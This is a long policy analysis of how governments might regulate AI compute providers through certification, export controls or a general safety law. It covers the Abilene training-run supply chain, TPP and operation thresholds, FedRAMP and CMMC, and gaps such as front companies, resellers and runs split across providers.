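# Regulating the suppliers of AI computing power: separate certification, export controls or a general safety law

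## Cloud firms, chip makers and the regulatory choice

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. This continuous use of many chips to produce one model is called a training run. The firm that trains the model, the developer, often owns few of the chips and rents them from a cloud company. The cloud company buys them from one of a handful of chip designers and may itself rent the building that houses them. Firms that supply computing power this way are usually called compute providers.

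The United States began to regulate the supply of AI computing power in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian and dual-use goods, administers those restrictions. Researchers and officials have since proposed requiring compute providers to secure their facilities, identify their customers, report very large computing runs and stop serving customers who break the rules. A government could make these duties conditions of a certificate that providers must hold, or include them in its export controls or a general AI safety law.

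### One training run, from chip to model

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a convenient example because more of its supply chain is public than usual. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the model came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip) at its Stargate site in Texas. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) places the run in Abilene and says it lasted 90 to 120 days, which is best treated as an estimate.

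TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that the chips were Nvidia's. Nvidia designs chips and has a foundry make them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. Other contractors package and test them, and server makers mount them in racks. Infobae's figures for the GB200 rack, the model installed at Abilene, imply 72 GPUs and about 140 kilowatts per rack. At that density, a run on 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 racks and draw nearly 200 megawatts before cooling.

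Those racks stand on a campus that the data-center firm Crusoe developed on land owned by another company, Lancium, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Crusoe (2024) announced that it would design, build and operate the first two buildings, and that funds managed by Blue Owl, an asset manager, and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure would sponsor them. One customer, described only as "a Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" (a very large cloud company), had leased all of the space. Oracle began delivering the racks in June 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership*. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

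The table shows what each party in this chain holds. Its last two columns describe the usual commercial arrangement, but the contracts at Abilene may divide these powers differently.

| Step | At Abilene | Holds the hardware | Knows who trains the model | Can stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia | Not after sale | Knows its large buyers, not always their customers | No, but can refuse later sales |
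| Foundry, packaging and testing | TSMC and other contractors | Until delivery | Knows the designer | No |
| Server maker | Not named in these accounts | Until delivery | Knows who buys the racks | No |
| Data-center operator | Crusoe | Holds the building, power and cooling | Knows its tenant | Only by cutting power or cooling |
| Cloud company | Oracle | Yes | Yes, if it rents to the developer directly | Yes, by closing the account |
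| Reseller | None publicly known | Usually no | Yes, and may be the only firm that does | Yes, for its own customers |
| Developer | OpenAI | No | It is the customer | Yes, its own run |

When a reseller buys computing capacity in bulk and rents it out, the cloud company's invoice names the reseller, not the firm training the model, which is why rules on customer checks tend to cover the customer's customer. BIS faced the same problem in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, since rescinded. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that BIS split its approval program for data centers partly because different parties may own the building, guard it, own the chips, control the logins and use the computing power. A rule on data centers therefore has to specify which of these parties it covers.

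Some developers have no outside provider. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) contrasts OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use, with the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, whose parent companies own enormous amounts of it. Google also designs its own chips, the TPUs, and on Epoch AI's estimates held more computing power than any other firm at the end of 2025. SpaceX trains models and has started renting out capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. Oracle at Abilene is reasonably close to a neutral party between government and developer, but Google hardly fits that description. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the fullest treatment of the provider's role, counts in-house supply as compute provision too, because a company could otherwise escape a rule by not calling itself a customer.

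### Why regulators look to suppliers

There are few firms to supervise. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The exact share is uncertain because the data miss some owners. Nvidia's sales are similarly concentrated, with four or five customers bringing in about half of its data-center revenue, according to company disclosures compiled by Epoch AI. Banks, the usual model for customer checks, are far more numerous than these firms.

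The hardware also stays in one place. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) rates training as the hardest kind of AI work to relocate, because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly and tolerate little delay. A developer who loses access at one site needs another of similar size that is already built and powered.

Selling a chip gives up more control than renting out access to it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a government cannot recall an exported chip or govern what its owner does with it later, and that small purchases can add up to a large cluster. A provider can cut off rented access. On this argument, a ban on renting to Chinese firms would be a mistake because it would push them toward hardware that nobody in the United States can switch off. That conclusion depends on providers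 monitoring how customers use the chips and on a government being willing to act. Without both, renting would still give Chinese firms the computing power without that control.

### Totals and rates

An operation is a single calculation, typically one multiplication or addition of two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of operations it uses:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

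Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI puts the peak speed of the whole Abilene site at 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A customer that rented a quarter of the site for 100 days at 35 percent utilization could do a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. With the whole site at the same utilization, the rate would be four times as high and the customer would reach that total in 25 days. This is an illustration, not an estimate for Astra, and the chips would perform roughly half as many operations on 16-bit numbers.

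Regulators use both the rate of computing and the total number of operations. BIS measures chip speed as total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers involved, so that a chip doesn't look faster merely because its maker quotes the speed for shorter numbers. TPP and aggregate TPP, the sum over a group of chips, are both rates, so a limit written in TPP caps how fast a customer can compute at any moment but not for how long. A limit on total operations applies to the run as a whole, but unless the customer declares the total beforehand, the provider can be sure of it only after the operations have happened. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, used a total for reporting training runs and a rate for reporting large clusters.

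The rate of computation matters most when a developer is trying to evade the limit. The developer could train a model partly with one provider and finish it with another, so that neither sees a total above the limit. Each provider would still see a customer computing fast enough to pass the limit if it continued, so Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate both the total and the rate.

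### What a provider can and cannot see

Providers already collect information about customers and their usage to send bills and keep machines running. Heim and colleagues, drawing on privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers, sort this information by how easily a customer can falsify it. Names, addresses and payment details are easy to fake. The type of chip and the hours of use are nearly impossible to fake, since the provider controls the hardware and charges for it. Power consumption, network traffic among the machines and how busy each chip is fall in between. A customer can distort these readings, but probably with some loss of performance.

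A provider can often tell from such readings what kind of work is running. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine routine readings per second from Nvidia chips, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. They trained a classifier to detect whether each run was AI training. It was right 98.2 percent of the time without access to code or data, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads when it had not been trained on that kind. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, needed only an electrical probe on a single Nvidia H200. They used five-second recordings of its power draw to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on models that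 were not in the classifier's training data.

These results are good, but they come from very small tests. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with up to eight data-center chips, and a large run uses ten thousand times as many. Their classifier also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the runs that were not training. In practice, a provider would first screen customers by how many chips they use. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers, and only a few customers hold tens of thousands of linked chips at once. The provider could resolve a false alarm about one of those customers with a phone call.

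A provider normally cannot see the customer's code, training data or model, because cloud contracts bar it from access except with permission, for maintenance or under legal compulsion. It may therefore know that a customer trained something for 100 days on 100,000 chips without knowing whether the resulting model writes advertising copy or finds flaws in power-grid software. Power use may not reveal the difference, since two runs with different purposes can use power in much the same pattern. Finding out what a model can do requires testing it, and the provider has no access to the model. Trusted execution environments, sealed areas inside a chip that can certify what ran there, might one day let a customer prove selected facts about a run, such as which tests it performed, without revealing the rest. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial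 use.

Even the distinction between training and inference may stop being useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that developers increasingly improve a model's performance by using more computing power when it runs, or by adapting it after the main training. A provider that watches only for large training runs would miss those gains.

### Three designs

Separate certification regulates the provider itself. An authority, or an auditor on its behalf, examines a firm or facility in advance against a published standard, which might cover physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks. The certificate is then valid for a fixed period. It has force only if the provider loses something by not having it. In a footnote, Heim and colleagues mention two ways to arrange this. One is to require a charter or registration, as with US banks, which may not take federally insured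 deposits without a charter. The other is to tie the security duties to a license to acquire AI chips.

Export controls start with the chip. The government requires permission to export it and sets conditions on how the recipient may use it, including whom the recipient may serve. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In November 2026, BIS released an interim rule extending its controls to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of capacity to companies based in China and certain other countries (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

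Checks under a general safety law focus on the model. The main duties fall on the developer, who might have to notify the government of a large training run, test the resulting model and report the findings. The cloud provider supports these checks by keeping usage records and comparing them with what the customer declared. It can refuse to begin a run above a set size until the customer proves it has notified the government, and it can stop a run if the government orders it to.

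### Three aims

One aim is to keep computing power from adversaries, and the practical worry is that they will rent it abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared free to rent time on them in data centers in countries such as Malaysia. To stop such rentals, the government needs to know who the customer is and who owns that customer, but it doesn't need to know anything about the model.

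Another aim is to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training run. Protecting them depends on the provider's own defenses, even when the customer is entirely trustworthy. Heim and colleagues judge that good industry practice stops most opportunistic attackers but is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed ones. A secure data center also does little to protect the weights if the developer's employees can carry them out.

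A government may also want to find dangerous training within its own borders. The customer is then a known domestic company acting lawfully, but it is unclear what its model will be able to do, and that is the question a cloud provider is least able to answer.

A condition on chip exports could not have applied to the Astra run, because an American company used American-owned servers in Texas. A certificate could have tested the security of Oracle's systems and Crusoe's buildings, but it would have stayed valid whatever OpenAI trained there. A safety law could have regulated OpenAI directly, but it would not cover a Chinese firm renting from a Malaysian operator unless it applied abroad. Egan and Heim propose one scheme of customer checks for both export control and domestic safety, on the sensible ground that both begin with knowing who uses the most computing power. After that, export control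 may require the provider to turn away a foreign adversary, while domestic safety requires someone else to examine the developer's model, because the provider cannot.

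## What certification means, and how it differs from licensing, registration and customer checks

Official schemes do not use words like "certified", "licensed" and "authorized" consistently. FedRAMP, which vets the security of cloud services for the US government, used to grant a service an "authorization", and an agency that wanted to use the service then issued its own "Authorization to Operate". In May 2026 FedRAMP renamed its approval "certification". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the aim was to stop people confusing the two approvals. FedRAMP finds that a service meets a security standard, and each agency decides whether to use it.

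Certification of this kind assesses a firm or facility in advance, whereas a license is government permission for a specific transaction or activity that is otherwise forbidden. A cloud company might hold a certificate for its data center and still need a license to rent 5,000 of that center's chips to a particular foreign customer.

### Six instruments compared

Certification and licensing are two of six instruments that appear in plans for regulating compute providers. The table describes the usual form of each.

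| Instrument | Subject | When | Who decides | How long it lasts | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | A firm, facility or service, against a published standard | Before use, then at intervals | An independent assessor, a government body or both | A fixed period, often with yearly reviews | Nothing happens, unless a law or a buyer requires the certificate |
| License | One transaction or activity, such as a chip export or a training run | Before it takes place | The government | For that transaction, or until an expiry date | The activity is illegal |
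| Registration | The firm's identity and the facilities it runs | When it enters the business | The agency that keeps the list, usually checking only that the entry is complete | Until the firm leaves or the entry lapses | Operating is an offense |
| Reporting duty | An event, such as a very large run or a new cluster of chips | When the event is planned or has happened | Nobody at first: the firm reports and officials may follow up | One event or reporting period | The firm pays a penalty, but the event itself stays lawful |
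| Self-attestation | A firm or service, against a standard | Before a contract, then often yearly | The firm itself | Until the next statement is due | The firm loses the contract, and a false statement can bring a lawsuit |
| Customer checks | The customer, its owners and its planned use | Before the account opens, and again when the use changes | The provider | As long as the customer stays | The provider must refuse the customer or risk a penalty |

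A scheme's name is a poor guide to how strict it is. Most registries accept anyone who fills in the form, but US laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens must be inspected to register. Some schemes combine certification and licensing. BIS assesses validated end users and approved chip designers in advance, as a certifier would, and then exempts their shipments from some license requirements.

A customer check can also depend on a license or certificate. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could verify whether a customer's AI system has the license or certificate that the law requires, and refuse to run the system if it doesn't. The provider would carry out the check, but the government would judge the system.

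### Voluntary and compulsory certificates

A cloud company without FedRAMP certification can still sell to banks, hospitals and AI developers, and loses only federal business. A company that sells office software to government departments therefore has a strong incentive to get certified, while an operator that has leased its whole site to a single AI developer and has no federal customers has a weak one.

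A legislature could go further and prohibit anyone from renting out more than a certain number of AI chips without a certificate. In practice, the certificate would then work much like a license to operate. But an official deciding on a license can often refuse for reasons outside any checklist, such as foreign policy, whereas an applicant that meets a published standard would probably still have a strong claim to its certificate. Providers would value that predictability, but it might not suit a government that wants to keep the discretion to refuse.

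### FedRAMP

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, runs FedRAMP. The program began in 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in late 2022. FedRAMP certifies a "cloud service offering", meaning a particular product, so one company can have both certified and uncertified services.

The rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in June sort offerings into four classes. Class A is a transitional grade for providers working toward a higher class, and Classes B, C and D replace the old low, moderate and high levels. Providers can be certified by two routes, which have different standards. The older route, Rev5, uses controls from SP 800-53, a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalog of security measures that covers matters such as account management, remote access and failed log-ins. The newer route, 20x, relies more on automated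 testing. A Class C provider must check each of the program's key security indicators by at least two automated methods, and a Class D provider by at least four. FedRAMP granted the first full 20x certification at Class C only in November 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* predicts that Rev5 status will end by the end of 2028.

For Classes B to D, an independent assessor that FedRAMP recognizes must have completed an assessment within the three months before the application. An assessor can update an older assessment by reviewing what has changed since, up to a limit of nine months. The provider must also have verified its whole application package within the previous seven days. Class A is easier because a provider can rely on an outside audit from the past year, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, a common commercial security audit. A provider applying through a sponsoring agency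 also needs a signed Authorization to Operate from that agency.

Providers hire these assessors directly, as FedRAMP's *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* acknowledges. An assessor that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one, a familiar weakness of private auditing. FedRAMP can choose which assessors it recognizes, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

To keep a certificate, a provider must undergo an independent assessment every year and publish continuing reports on its service. It must also answer email sent to its security contact. In 2025 FedRAMP tried to pass on an emergency directive from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and found that many messages never reached the providers. It now tests the security contact of every certified offering each quarter. In the July 2026 test, the providers of 652 offerings answered and those of 10 did not. The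 10 included products of Accenture Federal Services, Forcepoint and CGI Federal. FedRAMP had written several times and had asked the providers' government customers for help. It named the 10 publicly and gave their providers until August 4 to submit a plan for correcting the fault, or have their certification revoked the next day.

The episode shows that FedRAMP is willing to threaten to withdraw certification over a fault that is easy to detect and hard to dispute. It allows more time for other failures. If a provider lacks proper procedures for reporting security incidents, FedRAMP asks for a corrective plan and allows three months before it may revoke certification. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* warns that providers also risk losing certification if they do not move to the 2026 rules.

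The FedRAMP home page listed 557 certified services in November 2026, and 37 certified under 20x. The July contact test covered 662 offerings, so the program probably counts them differently for different purposes. GSA (2025) reported 114 authorizations in fiscal 2025 by July, more than double the previous year's total. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that, after 20x launched that spring, an authorization took about five weeks, down from an average of over a year in 2024.

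Cost is much harder to establish. The statute requires FedRAMP to review the cost of independent assessments regularly. In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed making providers and assessors report their figures. Companies objected that these were private commercial contracts, and some commenters warned that firms might falsify the numbers. FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026) announced that it had dropped the plan and would rely on public information. The most detailed breakdown therefore comes from Federal Times (2016), which published average costs for four providers that had gone through an earlier version of the process: $1.1 million for engineering, $400,000 for documentation, $500,000 for the outside assessment and $250,000 for reviews and updates, then $1 million a year for monitoring. The totals ranged from $500,000 to $4 million. Even the highest total would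 be trivial for a company building a large AI data center, but not for a small company that rents out a few racks.

### The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has a certification program for its contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The program created almost no new security duties. The department's *About CMMC* (2025) describes it as assessing whether contractors comply with existing rules on protecting federal information. Contractors had long promised to follow those rules.

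There are three levels (Morgan Lewis, 2026). Level 1 has 15 basic controls for contractors that handle ordinary contract information. Level 2 has the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 and applies to "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. Level 3 adds 24 requirements from NIST SP 800-172. Contractors assess themselves at Level 1 and for some Level 2 contracts. The plan was to require assessment by an accredited private assessor for other Level 2 contracts and by the department's own assessment center for Level 3.

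Level 2 requires a company to score at least 80 percent and to state each year that it still complies (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). A company with some controls missing can hold a conditional status, but it must close the gaps within 180 days. Under the program's regulation, a Level 2 certificate lasts three years. The regulation also lets the department send in its own assessors, whose findings take precedence over an existing certificate.

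The department began with self-assessment in November 2025 and planned to start requiring outside assessment at Level 2 on November 10, 2026. It suspended that requirement on July 13, 2026, and made the pause formal on September 3. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* quotes the department's argument that compliance was driving innovative companies out of defense work. Self-assessments and some government assessments continue. Contractors must still protect the same information, and Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* notes that the Justice Department can use the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government, to investigate companies that misstate their compliance.

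The counts of certified firms come from companies that sell compliance services, so they deserve some caution. SecurityWeek quoted the head of one such company as saying that 270 final certificates had been issued, while 80,000 contractors needed Level 2. A later estimate, in Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*, puts the certified share at 1.4 percent six months before the deadline. The main constraint was a shortage of assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that there were only around 100 in May 2026, when experts thought the program needed thousands. On those figures, each assessor would have had to examine about 750 companies by November.

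Level 3 was also expensive. The department estimated that a small business would pay $2.7 million to put the controls in place and $490,000 a year to maintain them, on top of the cost of Level 2 (as cited in Greenberg Traurig, 2025). A certificate for large compute providers would have less of this problem, because it would cover far fewer and much richer firms. If it also covered every small reseller of chip time, its problems would be more like CMMC's.

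The pause did not make certification wholly voluntary, because a large customer can require its suppliers to be certified even after the government has stopped doing so. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a Redspin survey in which 78 percent of contractors either held a Level 2 certificate or were still working toward one. Only 23 percent of prime contractors, the firms that contract directly with the department, said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. Redspin carries out CMMC assessments and has an interest in the result, but the finding about prime contractors is plausible.

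By September the department had received more than 1,100 responses on reform, and over half of the respondents supported the pause. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants a program that depends less on point-in-time assessments, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps in late October.

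### A secure facility and a safe training run

Both programs certify that an organization protects information. Their assessors check who can log in, how the network restricts traffic and whether anyone records changes to the system. They do not check what customers compute, so a provider could pass at the highest level while a customer trained a model that helps people write malware.

Heim and colleagues divide a provider's possible duties into securing its infrastructure, keeping records, verifying customers and their activities, and enforcing rules by cutting off access. They compare these with the duties of airlines, which must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people. Inspecting an airline's cockpit doors would not show whether it had carried a passenger with a forged passport, and inspecting a provider's security would likewise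 not show whether it verifies its customers properly.

Judging a training run would require a different assessor working at a different time. A security assessor can inspect a data center before any customer arrives, but nobody can test a model until it exists, and the provider normally has no access to it then. An assessor therefore could not fully verify a provider's claim to offer "safe AI training", but could test the narrower claim that the provider operates securely.

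### The front company

The differences matter most when something goes wrong at a provider with a perfect record. Suppose a cloud company holds the strictest security certificate available and passes its annual assessment in March. In June it rents 10,000 chips to a start-up in Singapore that has a website, a local director and a bank account. The start-up is a front for a Chinese company on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign parties that need a license to receive controlled items. The Chinese company pays the bills through intermediaries, and its engineers log in to train a model.

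In March, the assessor correctly found that guards controlled the doors and the systems recorded every log-in, and this is probably still true. These measures also protect the hidden customer's model from theft as well as they protect anyone else's. Revoking the certificate would punish the provider for something that nobody had assessed.

Customer checks failed, and the right remedy depends on how. If the provider asked only for a name and a credit card, it neglected its duty and a penalty is the obvious response. If it followed every required step but the start-up's papers were good forgeries, it complied and the check still failed. A fine would not help much in that case, and the government would need to require better questions or share what it knows about the owners. A better check might begin with the size of the order, which is much harder to fake than a name. If a start-up has no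 known product or investors but can pay for 10,000 chips, it should be able to explain where the money comes from.

President Biden's rescinded 2023 order called for US cloud companies to identify only their foreign customers. If the same Chinese company had set up its front start-up in Delaware, the start-up would have counted as an American customer, and the cloud company might have had no duty to check it. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the checks to domestic customers who use very large amounts of computing power. The main purpose was to find risky training in the United States, but the extension would also have closed this gap.

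Suppose the deal also needed an export license, as some rentals of this kind do under the interim rule BIS released in November 2026. Nobody applied, because the provider believed it was serving an ordinary start-up. Officials never saw the transaction, so they made no mistake about it. A license requirement that depends on the customer's identity cannot work until someone has established that identity. If BIS had received an application naming the start-up and approved it, licensing would have failed too.

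The provider's registration would still be accurate. A report to the government on the rental would contain a false name but the correct dates and number of chips, which investigators could later use to work out how large a model the hidden customer had trained. Whether a self-attestation was true would depend on its wording. The provider could truthfully say "We have implemented all 110 controls," but "we do not serve companies on the Entity List" would be false, though the provider might believe it.

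The certificate would look worse if its standard had included customer checks. The assessor would then have had to check a sample of customer files in March, and a pattern of careless approvals would have been a reason to withhold certification. Even then, the start-up signed up in June, after the assessment. A yearly assessment could show that the provider had a sound procedure, but the provider would still have to apply it to each new customer.

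## Which providers and training runs a rule would cover

If the 10,000 chips that the Singapore start-up rented were Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip from 2022, the rental would be about 13 times the size at which a foreign data center now needs a US license to serve Chinese companies. That license rule counts the chips a customer can use. The AI safety bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would not cover a model trained on the same chips for 90 days, because it counts the operations used in training and the total would fall below its threshold.

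### Three kinds of threshold

A threshold on installed capacity applies to the chips a firm holds or a site contains, regardless of who uses them. President Biden's 2023 order took this approach to large computing clusters. According to MeriTalk, it covered anyone who might "acquire, develop, or possess" one. The order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for machines at a single site. In September 2024 BIS proposed quarterly reports on such clusters and on large training runs. Companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm that every quarter, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. BIS had not finalized the proposal when President Trump rescinded the order.

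The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centers in the country will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those figures would show roughly how much computing power a site has, but not who rents it.

A threshold on capacity supplied to a customer does not depend on the size of the site. The current US example is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center that will give certain foreign companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargo that includes China, Russia and Iran. A data center in France with 50,000 chips and only French customers stays below the limit.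 National Law Review points out that a data center in Texas is outside this control whoever its customers are, because nobody has exported its chips.

A threshold on total operations applies to each model separately. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would cover any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The bill would place its duties on the developer, although a cloud provider might hold the best independent record of the operations.

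In January 2024, BIS proposed that US cloud companies report foreign customers' transactions that "could result in the training of a large AI model" with potential uses in malicious cyber activity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Without a numerical threshold, a provider would have to guess at the abilities of a model it normally cannot see.

### What the 12,000,000 limit counts

It is unclear whether the BIS limit applies to each covered company or to all of them together. WilmerHale describes it as counting the access that covered companies receive, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes supply to a single company. BIS's introduction to the rule uses both the singular and the plural. If a data center rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese firms, each firm has about 4.7 million TPP and the three together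 have about 14.2 million. A cautious operator will apply the limit to the combined total.

TPP measures how fast chips can compute, not how much computing a customer does in total. Read literally, the limit therefore covers a customer that rents 800 H100s for an afternoon but not one that rents 700 for three years, even though the second could do thousands of times as much computing.

BIS has a separate test based on one customer's share of a data center's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS reads an older control as covering chips exported for a data center if its main remote user is a covered company with more than 50 percent of the center's total computing power. A site that rented 250 of its 400 H100s to one Chinese firm would meet this test despite being below 12,000,000 TPP.

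The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule measured deliveries, letting exporters send each final recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year without a license, as Mondaq notes. A recipient could therefore have expanded its cluster every year. The new limit is less than half as high and doesn't reset each year.

### From TPP to a training run

The usual server version of the H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. National Law Review uses 15,832, which matches the chip's 8-bit speed, 1,979 trillion, multiplied by 8. Exceeding 12,000,000 TPP takes 759 chips at the lower figure and 758 at the higher. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for a mode that skips zeros in the calculation, but TPP excludes that mode.

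Assume that the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed, a reasonable figure for a well-run training job, and work for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

At that rate the customer would need about ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s. If the customer stayed just under the BIS limit at every data center, it would have to rent from 43 of them and find a way to run a single training job across them all.

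The table puts four limits on the same scale, using H100s, 16-bit operations and the same 40 percent.

| Limit | What it counts | H100s | Aggregate TPP | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS rule of November 2026 | Access by covered foreign companies | 759 | 12 million | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| AI Diffusion Rule, rescinded | Yearly deliveries to one recipient | 1,700 | 26.9 million | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
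| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Operations used to train one model | 32,500, for a 90-day run | 514 million | 10²⁶ |
| Biden order's cluster limit, rescinded | Chips installed at one site | 101,000 | 1.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

The last two rows depend heavily on the bit length of the numbers used in training. A developer that trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic could do twice as many operations on the same chips, so about 16,250 H100s would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations. The chips' TPP would stay the same, because TPP already adjusts for bit length. A law that counts operations should therefore specify how to count operations on shorter numbers, or it could treat two developers with identical hardware differently.

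It takes far fewer of the newer chips to reach the limits. National Law Review estimates that 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or five GB200 racks of the kind installed at Abilene, would exceed 12,000,000 TPP. Five such racks draw about 700 kilowatts. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. A data center of that size could run about 71 of these racks, with 15 times the computing power the new limit allows. Looking only for very large data centers would therefore miss many of the operators that now need a license.

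A rule on foreign access and a rule on the largest runs therefore cover mostly different providers. An operator in Malaysia with 1,000 H100s and one Chinese customer needs a license, though the customer would take eight years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations on those chips. Oracle needs no license to serve OpenAI from its Abilene site, which can complete such a run in weeks. A single threshold would work badly for both purposes. A domestic safety law set at 12,000,000 TPP would require reports on much ordinary commercial and university work, while an export rule set at 10²⁶ operations would let a Chinese company rent 30,000 H100s for three months.

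### Owners and landlords

A limit on capacity supplied to customers would not cover a developer that uses its own data centers, such as Google, unless the law treated internal use as supply. Heim and colleagues recommend that it do so. A limit on installed capacity would cover Google because it possesses the cluster, and a limit on total operations would cover it because it trains the model. Under either of these last two limits, Google would have to count and report its own computing.

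The government would then want to check the developer's figures against outside evidence, such as the electricity company's meter readings and chip delivery records. Nvidia could supply the delivery records for most firms, but for Google's own chips the government would have to ask the contractors that make and assemble them.

A landlord may own a data center in the everyday sense without owning any of its chips. Under the BIS rule, if a foreign data center begins to serve covered companies after the chips arrive, the license duty falls on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". WilmerHale reads the rule as applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, even an operator that had no part in importing it. A landlord that supplies only the building, power and cooling probably falls outside that description, because it cannot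 change who uses the chips. BIS could remove the doubt by defining "owner".

A landlord can still report its tenant's name and power use, which would give a rough idea of the number of chips. The cloud company that holds the chips should report how much computing they do and for whom.

### Resellers and divided runs

According to National Law Review, the BIS control covers indirect access, including access through an intermediary. Holland & Knight notes that it can also apply when the data center's customer is outside the listed countries but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

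Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s from each of two resellers, and both resellers lease their chips from the same data center. The company has access to 12.7 million TPP, but each reseller sees only half of that, and the data center sees two large customers, neither of them Chinese. The resellers would have to identify the company, and the data center would have to add its two rentals together. BIS's 2024 cloud proposal would have directly required foreign resellers of US cloud services to identify their customers, according to Greenberg Traurig (2024). Under the 2026 rule, data centers may have to obtain this information by contract, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to it.

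A developer could also divide a 10²⁶ run among three unrelated providers, each supplying about 10,800 H100s for the same 90 days. Each provider would then see only a third of the chips and a third of the operations, whereas the rate of computing would reveal a developer that used the providers one after another. Splitting the run this way is technically harder, because the three groups of chips have to keep exchanging results over long distances.

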